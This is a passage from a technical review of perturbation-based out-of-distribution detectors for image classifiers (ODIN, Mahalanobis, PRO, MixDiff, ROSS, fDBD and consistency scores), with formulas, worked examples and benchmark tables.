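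The formula seems to conflict with its purpose. Jevnisek and Avidan write that they want the gradient for the correct class to be larger than the others, but training minimises the loss, and minimising this quotient makes that gradient relatively smaller. The quotient is also at most 1. Because the probabilities sum to one, their gradients sum to zero, so the norm of the gradient for the correct class cannot exceed the sum of the other gradients' norms. With two classes the quotient is always exactly 1 and has no effect on training. With more classes it can vary, but λ is $10^{-6}$ in the main experiments, so the term adds at most a millionth to the loss for each image.

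The results are mixed. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, ODIN's average AUROC over ten OOD datasets rose from 89.1% to 93.6%, while accuracy fell by one point. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34, AUROC hardly changed, and on CIFAR-100 the ResNet-34's AUROC fell from 84.5% to 82.0%. Jevnisek and Avidan also plot the gradient norms of ID images, which spread towards higher values after GQ training, as they intended. But their tables give only one figure per network and don't show how much results vary between training runs. Because the new term has so small a weight, ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the gains. They report that detection barely changed when λ was up to 100,000 times larger, which would also be expected if the term had little influence.

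GQ can also fine-tune an existing network. One epoch (a single pass through the training data) was enough in an experiment with 30 ImageNet classes. However, each training step requires a lot of computation because it computes an input gradient for every class and then differentiates through those gradients to update the weights.

### Measuring distance in feature space

The Mahalanobis detector, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), works with the network's inner activations instead of its class probabilities. Let $f_\ell(x)$ be the list of activations, or features, that layer ℓ produces for an image. The developer computes the average features $\mu_{\ell,c}$ of each class *c* in the training data, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_\ell$ that describes how features vary around those averages. The squared Mahalanobis distance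 from an image to class *c* is

$$d_\ell(x,c) = \big(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\big)^\top \Sigma_\ell^{-1}\big(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\big)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in features that usually vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, and an image deviates from the class average by 2 in each. The first deviation contributes 2²/4 = 1 to the distance, and the second contributes 2²/0.25 = 16.

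For each layer, the detector finds the closest class $\hat c$ and moves the image a small step towards it:

$$\hat x = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x d_\ell(x,\hat c)\big)$$

As in ODIN, the perturbation makes the image look more in-distribution. At each layer, the detector then measures the distance from the perturbed image $\hat x$ to the closest class and uses the negative distance as the layer's score. The final score is a weighted sum of the layer scores. Each layer needs its own perturbed image, so a detector that uses *L* layers runs about *L* backward passes and *L* extra forward passes for every input.

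The layer weights come from a logistic regression trained to separate ID examples from OOD or adversarial ones, so this detector also needs examples of what it should reject. Hsu and colleagues tested a version that weights all layers equally and chooses ε from ID images. With a CIFAR-100 DenseNet and SVHN as the OOD data, it accepted 56.7% of the SVHN images at 95% TPR, compared with 17.5% for the original version tuned on SVHN. With CIFAR-10, the rates were nearly equal, at 9.4% and 9.2%. It is therefore hard to predict how much performance a developer loses by having no OOD examples. On the DomainNet photographs of new classes, the equal-weight version had an AUROC of 53.6%, close to chance.

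In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) treat a detector fitted on the same kind of data it is tested on as an upper bound on performance, and one fitted on a different dataset as the realistic case. They also adapt the method, designed for convolutional networks, to transformers, where they use only the part of each layer's activations that the model uses for classification.

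Their comparison also includes DOC and Rel-U, two detectors with an optional gradient step. DOC scores an input by the Gini impurity of its softmax probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over several classes. Rel-U learns which patterns of class probabilities tend to go with mistakes, so it needs labelled validation images, including some that the classifier misclassifies. Both detectors can flag OOD inputs, but they also aim to identify ID images that the classifier gets wrong.

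A perturbation can also help a detector that uses inner activations, even when the same perturbation makes the softmax score useless. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021) trained a skin-disease classifier on images from dermatoscopes, which are dermatologists' magnifying instruments, and used pictures from ordinary cameras and phones as OOD data. Their method first applies an ODIN-style step to each image with ε = 0.2 and *T* = 2, settings at which the softmax score does no better than chance. It then compares the image's activations with those of known ID images and searches each layer for the most unusual group of units.

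In the first convolutional layer, the perturbation raised the detector's AUROC from 41.6% to 85.4%, and summing over all layers gave 91.0%. MSP reached 74.4% and ODIN 74.5%. Kim and colleagues describe the approach as needing no prior knowledge of the OOD images, but they found the settings that ruin the softmax score by checking its performance on both of their OOD datasets. They also found that the detectors flagged OOD images of darker skin more successfully than those of lighter skin, and they suspect this is because the training data had too few images of dark skin. Such a detector might also reject valid images of dark skin too often, so a clinic would need to check its error rates for each group.

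### Lowering the score and keeping the minimum

ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector both perturb an image to make it look more in-distribution. Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection (PRO), from *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025), does the opposite. It takes an existing score *g*, such as MSP, and searches near the image for a point where the score is low.

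1. Compute the score of the original image, $g(x_0)$, and record it.
2. Run a backward pass and move every input value by ε in the direction that lowers the score:
$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x g(x_t)\big)$$
3. Compute the score of the new image and record it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image has taken *K* steps.
5. Return the lowest score on record.

Suppose an ID image has an MSP of 0.96 and an OOD image has an MSP of 0.97. Over three perturbation steps, the ID image scores 0.95, 0.94 and 0.94, and the OOD image scores 0.90, 0.78 and 0.83. PRO returns the lowest score for each image, 0.94 and 0.78, so the ID image now correctly ranks higher. Keeping the minimum matters because a step can overshoot and raise the score, as the OOD image's third step does. Chen and colleagues found that a large step raised many OOD scores even though it followed the gradient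 downwards.

The method depends on OOD scores being easier to move. For a score *g*, let

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big|g(x) - g(x+\delta)\big|$$

be the largest change that any perturbation δ can cause if it moves no input value by more than ε. With *P* as the ID distribution and *Q* as the OOD distribution, Chen and colleagues' central claim is that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\Delta(x)] > \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[\Delta(x)]$$

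This statement is about averages, which include increases as well as decreases, while PRO benefits only from decreases. The algorithm also searches a slightly different region from the one in the definition, because *K* steps of size ε can change an input value by as much as *K*ε.

To check the claim, Chen and colleagues took a single gradient step on each image and plotted the change in MSP. On CIFAR-10 classifiers, with and without robustness training, OOD scores shifted more than ID scores. On ImageNet classifiers, many ID scores stayed almost the same, but a notable share fell substantially.

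They also give a reason to expect PRO to work better on robust classifiers. Adversarial training replaces each training image with the worst nearby version of it, meaning the one with the highest loss. Suppose the average worst-case cross-entropy on ID images is below some number $\mathcal{E}$. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, and the top class's probability is never smaller than the correct class's. By Jensen's inequality, an average of probabilities is at least the exponential of the average of their logarithms. It follows that

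$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| < \varepsilon} p_{\max}(x+\delta)\Big] > e^{-\mathcal{E}}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the MSP. If the worst-case loss averages less than 0.1, the lowest confidence near an ID image averages more than 0.90. With a loss bound of 1, the guarantee drops to 0.37.

The bound does not cover OOD images. Chen and colleagues argue that training does nothing to make the network stable on inputs it never encounters. This is plausible but unproven, since stability learned on ID images could carry over to others. The premise also concerns the whole distribution *P*, whereas a developer controls the loss only on the training set. A network that is robust on its training images but fragile on new ones would satisfy the bound only for members.

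The experiments test this argument only loosely. They mostly use classifiers that rank highly in RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, for withstanding common image corruptions. Good performance on corrupted images does not establish the worst-case bound that the argument depends on.

The table compares MSP with PRO applied to MSP. The CIFAR figures are averages over six OOD datasets, and every FPR is measured at 95% TPR. LRR, AugMix-ResNeXt and the two CARD-Deck models are robust classifiers from RobustBench, and PixMix is a data augmentation method.

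| Classifier | OOD images | FPR, MSP | FPR, PRO | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | All six sets | 37.2% | 31.4% | 89.8% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-10, LRR | All six sets | 32.9% | 26.4% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10, AugMix-ResNeXt | All six sets | 25.2% | 25.1% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10, LRR-CARD-Deck | All six sets | 21.4% | 23.1% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Binary-CARD-Deck | All six sets | 25.2% | 29.1% | 92.2% | 91.8% |
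| ImageNet, ordinary | Near-OOD | 65.7% | 65.0% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | Far-OOD | 51.5% | 52.9% | 85.2% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet, PixMix | Near-OOD | 65.9% | 63.4% | 76.9% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet, PixMix | Far-OOD | 51.1% | 47.2% | 85.6% | 87.2% |

PRO reduced the FPR by about six percentage points on the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and on LRR. The AUROC hardly changed, so much of the benefit occurs near the 95% threshold. PRO helped most on near-OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the FPR fell from 53.1% to 38.2% on the ordinary classifier and from 44.9% to 30.9% on LRR. On MNIST, a far-OOD set of handwritten digits, PRO made detection worse with both classifiers.

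PRO can do better with a different base score. Chen and colleagues also applied it to GEN, a generalised form of entropy that measures how spread out the class probabilities are. On LRR, GEN alone had an average FPR of 42.9%, and PRO reduced it to 19.8%, the lowest of any method they tested on that classifier. On the ordinary classifier, PRO with GEN had an average FPR of 29.6%, higher than the 27.5% of a nearest-neighbour detector, which compares an image's features with stored features of ID images.

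PRO was not reliably more useful on robust classifiers. It raised MSP's FPR on the two CARD-Deck models and made almost no difference on AugMix-ResNeXt. The CARD-Deck models are ensembles of several networks, and Chen and colleagues note that most detectors perform much like MSP on them. The abstract claims a reduction of more than 10% on near-OOD inputs, which fits LRR but does not hold for robust classifiers in general.

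To explain the weaker results on ImageNet, Chen and colleagues applied the same perturbation, ε = 0.001, to classifiers with different numbers of classes. ID scores stayed near their original values on CIFAR-10 but shifted more as the number of classes increased. If ID and OOD scores both fall, taking the minimum separates them less.

These classifiers differ in input size as well as number of classes. ImageNet networks usually take images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 49 times as many input values as CIFAR images, and the effects of tiny changes add up across inputs. Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 better isolates the effect of the number of classes because the images are the same size. The benefit also disappeared on an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier, where PRO raised the near-OOD FPR from 54.8% to 56.1%.

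PRO takes very small steps. The example settings for MSP on CIFAR-10 are ε = 0.0003 and *K* = 3, in normalised units. With CIFAR's standard deviations, each step changes a brightness value by about 0.00007, roughly a nineteenth of ODIN's default step. Chen and colleagues selected the settings on the benchmark's validation data and warn that the best values can vary between networks. They advise keeping ε small because detection then improves steadily as *K* increases. A detector with *K* = 3 needs four forward passes and three backward passes.

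### Models available only through an interface

None of these methods works on a commercial service that returns only its outputs. Lee, Byun and colleagues, in *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments*, designed MixDiff for that situation. It needs no gradients and perturbs an image by blending it with another one, a technique called Mixup:

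$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)x_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $x_{\text{aux}}$ is an auxiliary image, and λ sets how much of the original remains.

In one MixDiff example, a model labels a photograph of a train as a bus with high confidence. MixDiff blends the photograph with another image, such as one of a camel, and blends photographs of real buses with the same image. If the model's uncertainty rises more for the train than for the buses, the train is more likely to be OOD. Lee and colleagues reason that the train has only some bus-like features, so blending disrupts the model's prediction more easily than it would for a real bus.

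For each target image, MixDiff averages the difference in uncertainty over *N* auxiliary images and *R* blending ratios:

$$\text{MixDiff} = \frac{1}{RN}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(s_{ir} - s^*_{ir}\big)$$

$s_{ir}$ is the model's uncertainty about the blended target, and $s^*_{ir}$ is its uncertainty about the blended ID images of the predicted class. The detector multiplies MixDiff by a tuned constant and adds the result to the model's uncertainty about the original image. Suppose the model is 95% confident that the train is a bus and 93% confident about a real bus. If blending reduces these to 55% and 80%, and uncertainty is one minus confidence, then MixDiff is 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25, which is evidence that the train is out-of-distribution.

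Comparing the target with real images from its predicted class, such as buses, is necessary because some auxiliary images disturb any picture they are blended with. Detection got worse when Lee and colleagues removed this comparison and used only the blended target's score, and also when they compared the target with random ID images instead. They prove that, for a simple linear classifier, a suitable auxiliary image exists for an OOD image with misleadingly high confidence. The proof does not show that a randomly chosen auxiliary image will work, so the method averages over several.

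Lee and colleagues tested MixDiff on CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. Averaged over five image benchmarks, MixDiff raised the AUROC of MSP from 87.5% to 88.9% and that of entropy from 89.1% to 90.0%. These gains are modest, but the researchers chose the settings once, on a separate dataset, for all the tests. MixDiff can also run when the model returns only a label, by checking whether the blended target gets labels that the blended ID images do not.

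For text, the method joins two sentences together because there is no natural way to average them. In the experiments, BERT, a language model, classified what users of a dialogue system wanted, and requests outside the known list counted as OOD. The average AUROC of MSP over four datasets rose from 89.4% to 89.8%. Joining texts makes the input longer, which limits the method to fairly short messages.

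Each target needs *N* × *R* queries beyond the original one. Two extra queries gave some improvement on CIFAR-100. The developer can process the labelled ID images in advance only if the auxiliary images are fixed. In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues used other images from the same test batch as auxiliaries, so the blended ID images would change with every batch. The method also works less well when the model is unsure about the ID images used for comparison.

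Random noise is a simpler kind of perturbation. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) presents ROSS, which scores many noisy copies of an input, then computes the median score and the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the scores from that median. If five copies score 0.91, 0.93, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.92, the median is 0.91 and the median absolute deviation is 0.01, so one extreme copy has little influence. The hypothesis behind ROSS, tested with PRO's methodology, is that scores vary less around ID inputs than around OOD inputs. Since ROSS needs only forward passes, it could run on a service that returns class probabilities.

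The ROSS paper argues that a detector of this kind inherently resists gradient-based attacks because it does not use gradients. But an attacker who has the weights can still use gradients to find an input that remains stable under noise. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested such an attack on a different detector, which measures how consistent a classifier's decisions are under perturbation. The attack aimed both to cause an error and to keep the decision stable. When it could change each input value by at most 4/255, the detector's AUROC for separating attacked images from clean ones fell to 9%, far below chance, because the attacked images had become *more* stable than the clean ones. However, the attack succeeded less often when it put more weight on stability. A developer who expects deliberate attacks should still test any perturbation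 detector against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Matching a method to the available access

The table compares the methods by the access, data and computation they need. Every method also needs some ID examples to set its threshold. *L* is the number of layers the detector uses, and the other letters are defined above.

| Access to the model | Method | Data for setting it up | Passes per input |
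|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, probabilities or logits | MixDiff | Labelled ID examples of each class, auxiliary inputs | 1 + *N* × *R* forward |
| Probabilities | ROSS | Validation data to choose the noise level | One forward per noisy copy |
| Weights | ODIN with ε from ID images | Unlabelled ID images | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Weights | PRO | Validation data to choose ε and *K* | *K* + 1 forward, *K* backward |
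| Weights and inner activations | Mahalanobis detector | Labelled training data, OOD examples to weight the layers | About 1 + *L* forward, *L* backward |
| Ability to retrain | Generalized ODIN | Labelled training data | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Ability to retrain or fine-tune | GQ loss, then ODIN | Labelled training data | 2 forward, 1 backward |

For a developer with access to the weights, PRO is a reasonable first choice for a classifier with about ten classes, especially if near-OOD inputs are the main concern. With a hundred classes or more, its advantage over MSP is small enough that the developer should confirm it before committing to the extra passes. Generalized ODIN has the lowest error rates on the small-image benchmarks, but its result on the DomainNet photographs is a reason to test it on unfamiliar classes before retraining a production model.

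## Checking whether in-distribution inputs are harder to manipulate

ODIN raises an image's score and PRO lowers it, yet both steps are meant to separate ID inputs from OOD inputs. A tempting explanation for both is that ID inputs are harder to manipulate. That premise runs together three claims:

- *ID confidence falls less under attack.* A step that aims to lower the classifier's confidence has less effect on an ID input than on an OOD input.
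- *ID inputs lie farther from a decision boundary.* A decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the top score, so changing the label of an ID input takes a larger change to the input.
- *ID scores respond less to any small change.* The score is flatter around an ID input, whichever way the input moves.

The score shifts that Chen and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 classifiers support the claim that in-distribution (ID) inputs are harder to manipulate with attacks. ODIN, however, relies on small changes shifting the scores of ID images more, and Liang and colleagues found larger gradients for those images. Both findings can hold because they concern steps in different directions, they use different units, and only Liang and colleagues also compared inputs of equal confidence.

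### Logits and probabilities can disagree

Suppose a two-class classifier gives an ID input a margin of 4.6 and an OOD input a margin of 0.85, and the ID input has a gradient twice as large. A small step could then lower the ID margin by 1.0 and the OOD margin by 0.5.

| | ID input | OOD input |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, before and after | 4.6 → 3.6 | 0.85 → 0.35 |
| Confidence, before and after | 0.990 → 0.973 | 0.701 → 0.587 |
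| Fall in margin | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Fall in confidence | 0.017 | 0.114 |
| Fall in log-confidence at *T* = 1 | 0.017 | 0.178 |
| Fall in log-confidence at *T* = 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00025 |

The ID input moves twice as far in logits and about seven times less in probability. With two classes, the confidence *p* depends only on the margin *m*, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x\, p = p(1-p)\,\nabla_x m$$

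The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.010 for the ID input and 0.210 for the OOD input, so a very small change in the margin changes the OOD confidence about 21 times as much as the ID confidence. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so when it is already close to 1, it barely changes even if the logits move a lot.

The log-probability that ODIN uses can behave either way, depending on the temperature. For two classes its gradient is

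$$\nabla_x \log S = \frac{1-S}{T}\,\nabla_x m$$

where *S* is the top probability at temperature *T*. At *T* = 1, the factor 1 − *S* is 0.01 for the ID input and 0.30 for the OOD input, so the log-probability moves much more for the OOD input. At *T* = 1,000, *S* is close to one half for both, the factor is nearly the same, and the change in log-probability is proportional to the change in margin. ODIN's gradient measurement at *T* = 1,000 therefore amounts to a measurement of logits, while PRO's score shifts are in probabilities.

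The direction of the step matters for the same reason. If the step raises the two margins by 1.0 and 0.5 instead, the ID confidence rises from 0.990 to 0.996 and the OOD confidence from 0.701 to 0.794. This brings the confidences closer together, but their difference in logits grows from 3.75 to 4.25. A lowering step moves the confidences further apart and the logits closer together. This is consistent with how ODIN pairs a raising step with a high temperature, while PRO uses a lowering step on ordinary softmax scores.

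Chen and colleagues also plotted how MSP and the energy score vary around four ID and four OOD images when the images move in random directions. MSP varied less around the ID images than around the OOD images. It was also generally more stable than the energy score, which combines the logits without turning them into probabilities and so has no upper limit. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the logits are less directly connected to the training loss. The upper limit on probabilities is a simpler explanation, at least for images with high confidence.

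### Comparing inputs of equal confidence

An OOD detector must rank ID inputs above OOD inputs, and a smaller fall in ID confidence does not by itself improve that ranking. In the example, the ID input ranks higher before and after either step. If the fall depended only on the clean confidence (the confidence before any perturbation) and never changed the order of two inputs, the perturbed score would rank every pair as MSP does. A perturbation improves on MSP only if ID and OOD inputs with similar clean confidence respond differently to it.

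Comparing only inputs of equal confidence also makes the result depend much less on whether the change is measured in margin or probability, and on whether the perturbation raises or lowers confidence. In a two-class problem, two inputs with the same confidence have the same margin, so the one that loses more margin also loses more probability. For a small enough step, raising and lowering confidence change the margin by nearly the same amount.

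Suppose both inputs start with a margin of 2 and a confidence of 0.881, and the ID input again moves twice as far. A lowering step reduces the ID confidence to 0.731 and the OOD confidence to 0.818, so the OOD input wrongly ranks higher. A raising step increases them to 0.953 and 0.924, which ranks them correctly. If the OOD input moved farther instead, the lowering step would give the correct ranking and the raising step the wrong one.

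Liang and colleagues' gradient measurements on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet imply that, to first order, ID images were on average easier to manipulate than equally confident OOD images. For PRO to help on a network, the reverse must be true there.

Chen and colleagues' results for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier suggest that whether in-distribution inputs are harder to manipulate depends on the OOD data. The table gives the AUROC of MSP, of ODIN and of PRO applied to MSP.

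| OOD images | MSP | ODIN (raises the score) | PRO (lowers the score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2% | 82.2% | 88.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 88.9% | 83.6% | 90.0% |
| SVHN | 91.5% | 84.6% | 92.4% |
| Places365, photographs of scenes | 88.9% | 85.1% | 89.7% |
| Textures | 89.9% | 86.9% | 89.1% |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 92.6% | 95.2% | 91.0% |

On four of the six datasets, PRO improved on MSP and ODIN made it worse, while on MNIST the reverse happened. We would expect this pattern if most of the OOD images responded more strongly to perturbation than equally confident ID images, and the MNIST digits responded less strongly. The comparison is only suggestive, because ODIN changes the temperature as well as the image, and PRO takes several steps and keeps the minimum. Chen and colleagues explain ODIN's losses by arguing that its step raises the false confidence of near-OOD images but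 leaves high ID confidence unchanged. The two-class calculation shows this effect at *T* = 1, but the ceiling on confidence disappears at a high temperature, so ODIN's failures there must have another cause.

### How far inputs lie from a decision boundary

To first order, the distance from an input to the boundary is its margin divided by the size of the margin's gradient. In the example, a step of fixed size reduces the ID margin by 1.0 and the OOD margin by 0.5. If the margins kept falling at those rates, the ID input would reach the boundary after 4.6 steps and the OOD input after 1.7. The ID input is farther from the boundary even though its logits are more sensitive. It would be closer only if its margin's gradient were more than about 5.4 times as large as the OOD input's.

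Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, measured distances to decision boundaries using the features in the network's penultimate layer, from which the logits are computed. If *z* is the vector of features, the logit of class *c* is $w_c^\top z + b_c$, where $w_c$ and $b_c$ are learned weights. The distance to class *c* is the length of the smallest change to *z* that would make the network predict *c*.

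Liu and Qin prove a lower bound on this distance that takes almost no computation:

$$\tilde D_c = \frac{f_{\hat y}(x) - f_c(x)}{\|w_{\hat y} - w_c\|_2}$$

The numerator is the gap between the top logit and the logit of class *c*. For the network to choose *c*, the change must move *z* at least to the flat surface where $\hat y$ and *c* tie, and the formula gives the distance to that surface. The true distance can be longer because a third class may win at the nearest point on the surface. For the class with the nearest surface, no third class can win there, so the bound is exact. Dividing by the length of the weight difference can change the order of the classes. A logit gap of 6 with a weight difference of length 2 gives a distance of 3, while a gap of 7 with a length of 3.5 gives a distance of 2.

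On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the average distance from an image to the boundaries of the other classes tended to be larger for CIFAR-10 images than for SVHN images. Liu and Qin also used this average distance alone as a detection score for an ImageNet ResNet-50. The score's AUROC was 90.5% against iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, and 83.1% against photographs of places. These results support the claim about boundaries on average and in feature space, but the distances for in-distribution and out-of-distribution images overlap considerably.

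Part of the overlap arises because distances grow as features move away from the average of the training features, for both ID and OOD images. An OOD image far from this average can have the same boundary distance as an ID image close to it. Liu and Qin therefore divide the average distance by the distance from *z* to the training average $\mu$:

$$\text{fDBD}(x) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c \neq \hat y}\frac{\tilde D_c}{\|z-\mu\|_2}$$

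The division raised the AUROC from 90.5% to 93.7% on iNaturalist and from 83.1% to 84.3% on the place photographs. The distance to the training average is nearly useless alone, with an AUROC between 42% and 59% on the four ImageNet tests. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, fDBD accepted an average of 31.1% of OOD images at 95% TPR, compared with 60.8% for MSP.

Liu and Qin support the pattern with a simplified model in which the features of each class form a round Gaussian cloud and OOD features lie more than two standard deviations from every class average. They prove that, among features at the same distance from the overall average, those within two standard deviations of a class average lie farther from the boundaries. But in a layer with 512 features, as in a standard ResNet-18, a typical point in such a cloud is about 23 standard deviations from the centre, so most ID features would not lie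 within two standard deviations of a class average. The proof describes the geometry near the class averages, so the measurements are better evidence about real images.

These distances are limited evidence about manipulation, because an attacker who wants any wrong label needs to cross only the nearest boundary, whereas fDBD averages over all of them. When Liu and Qin used only the closest boundaries, detection improved as they included more, so the nearest distance alone separates ID from OOD images less well than the whole set does.

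An attacker changes pixels, and a tiny change to the pixels can move the features a long way. Converting a feature distance into an input distance therefore requires knowing how quickly the features move when the image changes. If ID features respond more strongly, as ODIN's gradients would suggest, ID images lose some of their advantage in input space. A developer can measure input distance directly by running an attack at increasing sizes and recording the smallest one that changes the label, but this overestimates the distance if the attack misses a smaller change that would work.

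### When perturbations add information to the clean output

Calculating fDBD requires no perturbation, since it uses the features and logits of the original image. A perturbation is worth the extra computation only if the response contains information that the clean output lacks. Kalita and Singh examine this in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*. Most of their experiments concern error detection, which means finding inputs that the classifier mislabels. An ID photograph of a cat that the classifier labels "dog" is an error but not OOD. A score can be good at one task and poor at the other, so the study's OOD results need separate treatment.

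The study applies six mild perturbations to each image: a 2° rotation, a slight increase in brightness, a slight increase in contrast, weak Gaussian noise, a slight blur, and JPEG compression. None of them follows a gradient. Label stability is the share of the six perturbations that leave the predicted label unchanged. Confidence deviation is the average absolute change in the top probability. The consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus the confidence deviation. If five of the six versions keep the label and the confidence changes by 0.06 on average, the score is (0.833 + 0.94)/2 ≈ 0.89.

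The theory starts from what has to happen for a label to change. Let γ be the clean margin, and let Δ be the list of changes in the logits that an operation causes. For another class *j* to overtake the predicted class $\hat y$, the difference between their logits must shift by at least the gap between them, and that gap is at least γ. Hence

$$\gamma \le \Delta_j - \Delta_{\hat y} \le |\Delta_j| + |\Delta_{\hat y}| \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

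The last step holds because the sum of two absolute values is at most √2 times the Euclidean length of the vector they form. In the running example, the logits must move by at least 4.6/√2 ≈ 3.25 to erase a margin of 4.6, and by at least 0.60 to erase a margin of 0.85. Whether an operation changes the label depends on the clean margin, which is already known, and on the displacement Δ.

Kalita and Singh then derive a condition under which consistency is redundant. Label stability and confidence deviation are both functions of the clean logits and the displacements. Suppose that, among images with the same clean logits, the displacements are unrelated to whether the prediction is correct. Then, once the clean logits are known, the consistency results don't change the probability that the prediction is correct, so no score that includes them can have a higher AUROC than the best score that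 uses the clean logits alone. The same reasoning applies to OOD detection, with "in-distribution" in place of "correct". That best score might not be MSP, so a perturbation score could beat MSP even when the condition holds.

### Results for errors on clean images

The study covers 201 evaluations of convolutional networks, vision transformers and small ensembles. The images come from CIFAR-10, STL-10 (another set of labelled objects), a collection of outdoor scenes and OCTMNIST (a set of retinal scans). Every setup ran with three random seeds, and each run scored 1,000 images. Many of the networks kept their ImageNet weights except for a new final layer. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct predictions from errors.

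| Classifiers | MSP | Consistency score | Label stability alone | Cases where consistency beat MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, new final layer | 87.6% | 81.9% | 70.0% | 0 of 16 setups |
| Transformers, new final layer | 89.1% | 85.5% | 70.7% | 6 of 36 runs |
| Trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 90.4% | 78.1% | 3 of 42 runs |
| Thirteen varied networks on CIFAR-10 | 86.5% | 77.8% | 70.4% | 0 of 39 runs |
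| Ensembles of final layers | 85.4% | 78.6% | 67.8% | 0 of 36 runs |

The consistency score was worse than MSP in every family. For the first group, it was 5.7 percentage points worse (95% interval 4.3 to 7.3) and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Changing the definition of confidence deviation or the weight of the two components did not eliminate the deficit. Stronger operations lowered the score's AUROC on the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, from 90.3% at the mildest setting to 75.5% at the strongest.

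On average across runs, label stability did little better than chance at identifying errors the classifier made with high confidence. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, its AUROC was 50.8%, compared with 77.3% for the margin. Each run had only about 15 such errors, so the figures for individual runs are noisy.

To test the redundancy condition more directly, Kalita and Singh divided the images of 84 runs into ten groups by clean margin. Within each group that had enough errors, they checked whether a smaller average displacement indicated a correct prediction. The AUROC averaged 51.5% and exceeded 50% in only 37 of the 84 runs, so at a given margin, the logits of correct and wrong predictions moved by about the same amount. The test does not establish the exact condition in the theorem, because it matches images only on the margin, rather than the full set of logits, and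 measures only the size of the displacement, ignoring its direction. Still, the finding explains the poor results well, because labels mostly changed on images whose margins were already small.

The inequality also lets a developer identify stable predictions without perturbing the new images. The developer runs the six operations on unlabelled calibration images, records √2 times the largest displacement for each, and chooses a value *q* that about 95% of these records do not exceed. The developer then certifies any new image whose clean margin is above *q*. A certified image can change label only if √2 times its own largest displacement exceeds *q*. If a new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, the probability that it is certified and then changes label is at most 5%. The bound held in all 84 runs, but the method certified only 23.2% of images overall and 1.2%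 of CIFAR-10 images on the convolutional networks.

Averaging the class probabilities over flipped and slightly shifted copies of an image did beat MSP. On the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, the resulting confidence had an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 92.0% for MSP. Averaging can improve the estimate of the class probabilities, whereas the consistency score measures how much the copies disagree.

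### Results under noise and attack

The redundancy condition can fail when something has corrupted the clean output. Kalita and Singh tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 19 kinds of corruption, using the 14 networks trained fully on CIFAR-10. Over all corruptions, the consistency score detected errors slightly less well than MSP (AUROC 82.8% against 83.5%). On the four kinds of noise, however, it beat the margin by 5 to 11 percentage points. Blurring was the most useful operation on noisy images, where a score from blur alone reached 87.8%, against 75.3% for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards was probably caused by the noise.

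This advantage is hard to use without knowing which corruption is present, because the consistency score was about 4 points worse than the margin on blurred images. Kalita and Singh also trained a model to combine the consistency measures with confidence. The consistency measures improved the AUROC on an unfamiliar kind of noise by 6.7 points when the training data included other kinds of noise, but by only 0.2 points when it included every type of corruption except noise.

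The attack and OOD experiments used the same 14 networks. The attack repeatedly moved an image in the direction that increased the loss for its correct label, while keeping every input value within 2/255 or 8/255 of the original. The table shows the AUROC for separating clean CIFAR-10 images from attacked images and from two OOD datasets. Feature displacement is the distance the penultimate features move under the six operations.

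| Score | Attack, 2/255 | Attack, 8/255 | SVHN (far-OOD) | CIFAR-100 (near-OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.0% | 2.3% | 89.0% | 85.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 72.3% | 87.5% | 88.9% | 80.1% |
| Consistency score | 82.9% | 72.6% | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| Consistency under noise only | 58.3% | 6.1% | 91.0% | 84.6% |
| Label stability | 76.1% | 70.9% | 68.4% | 72.5% |
| Feature displacement | 91.4% | 88.8% | 76.8% | 81.1% |

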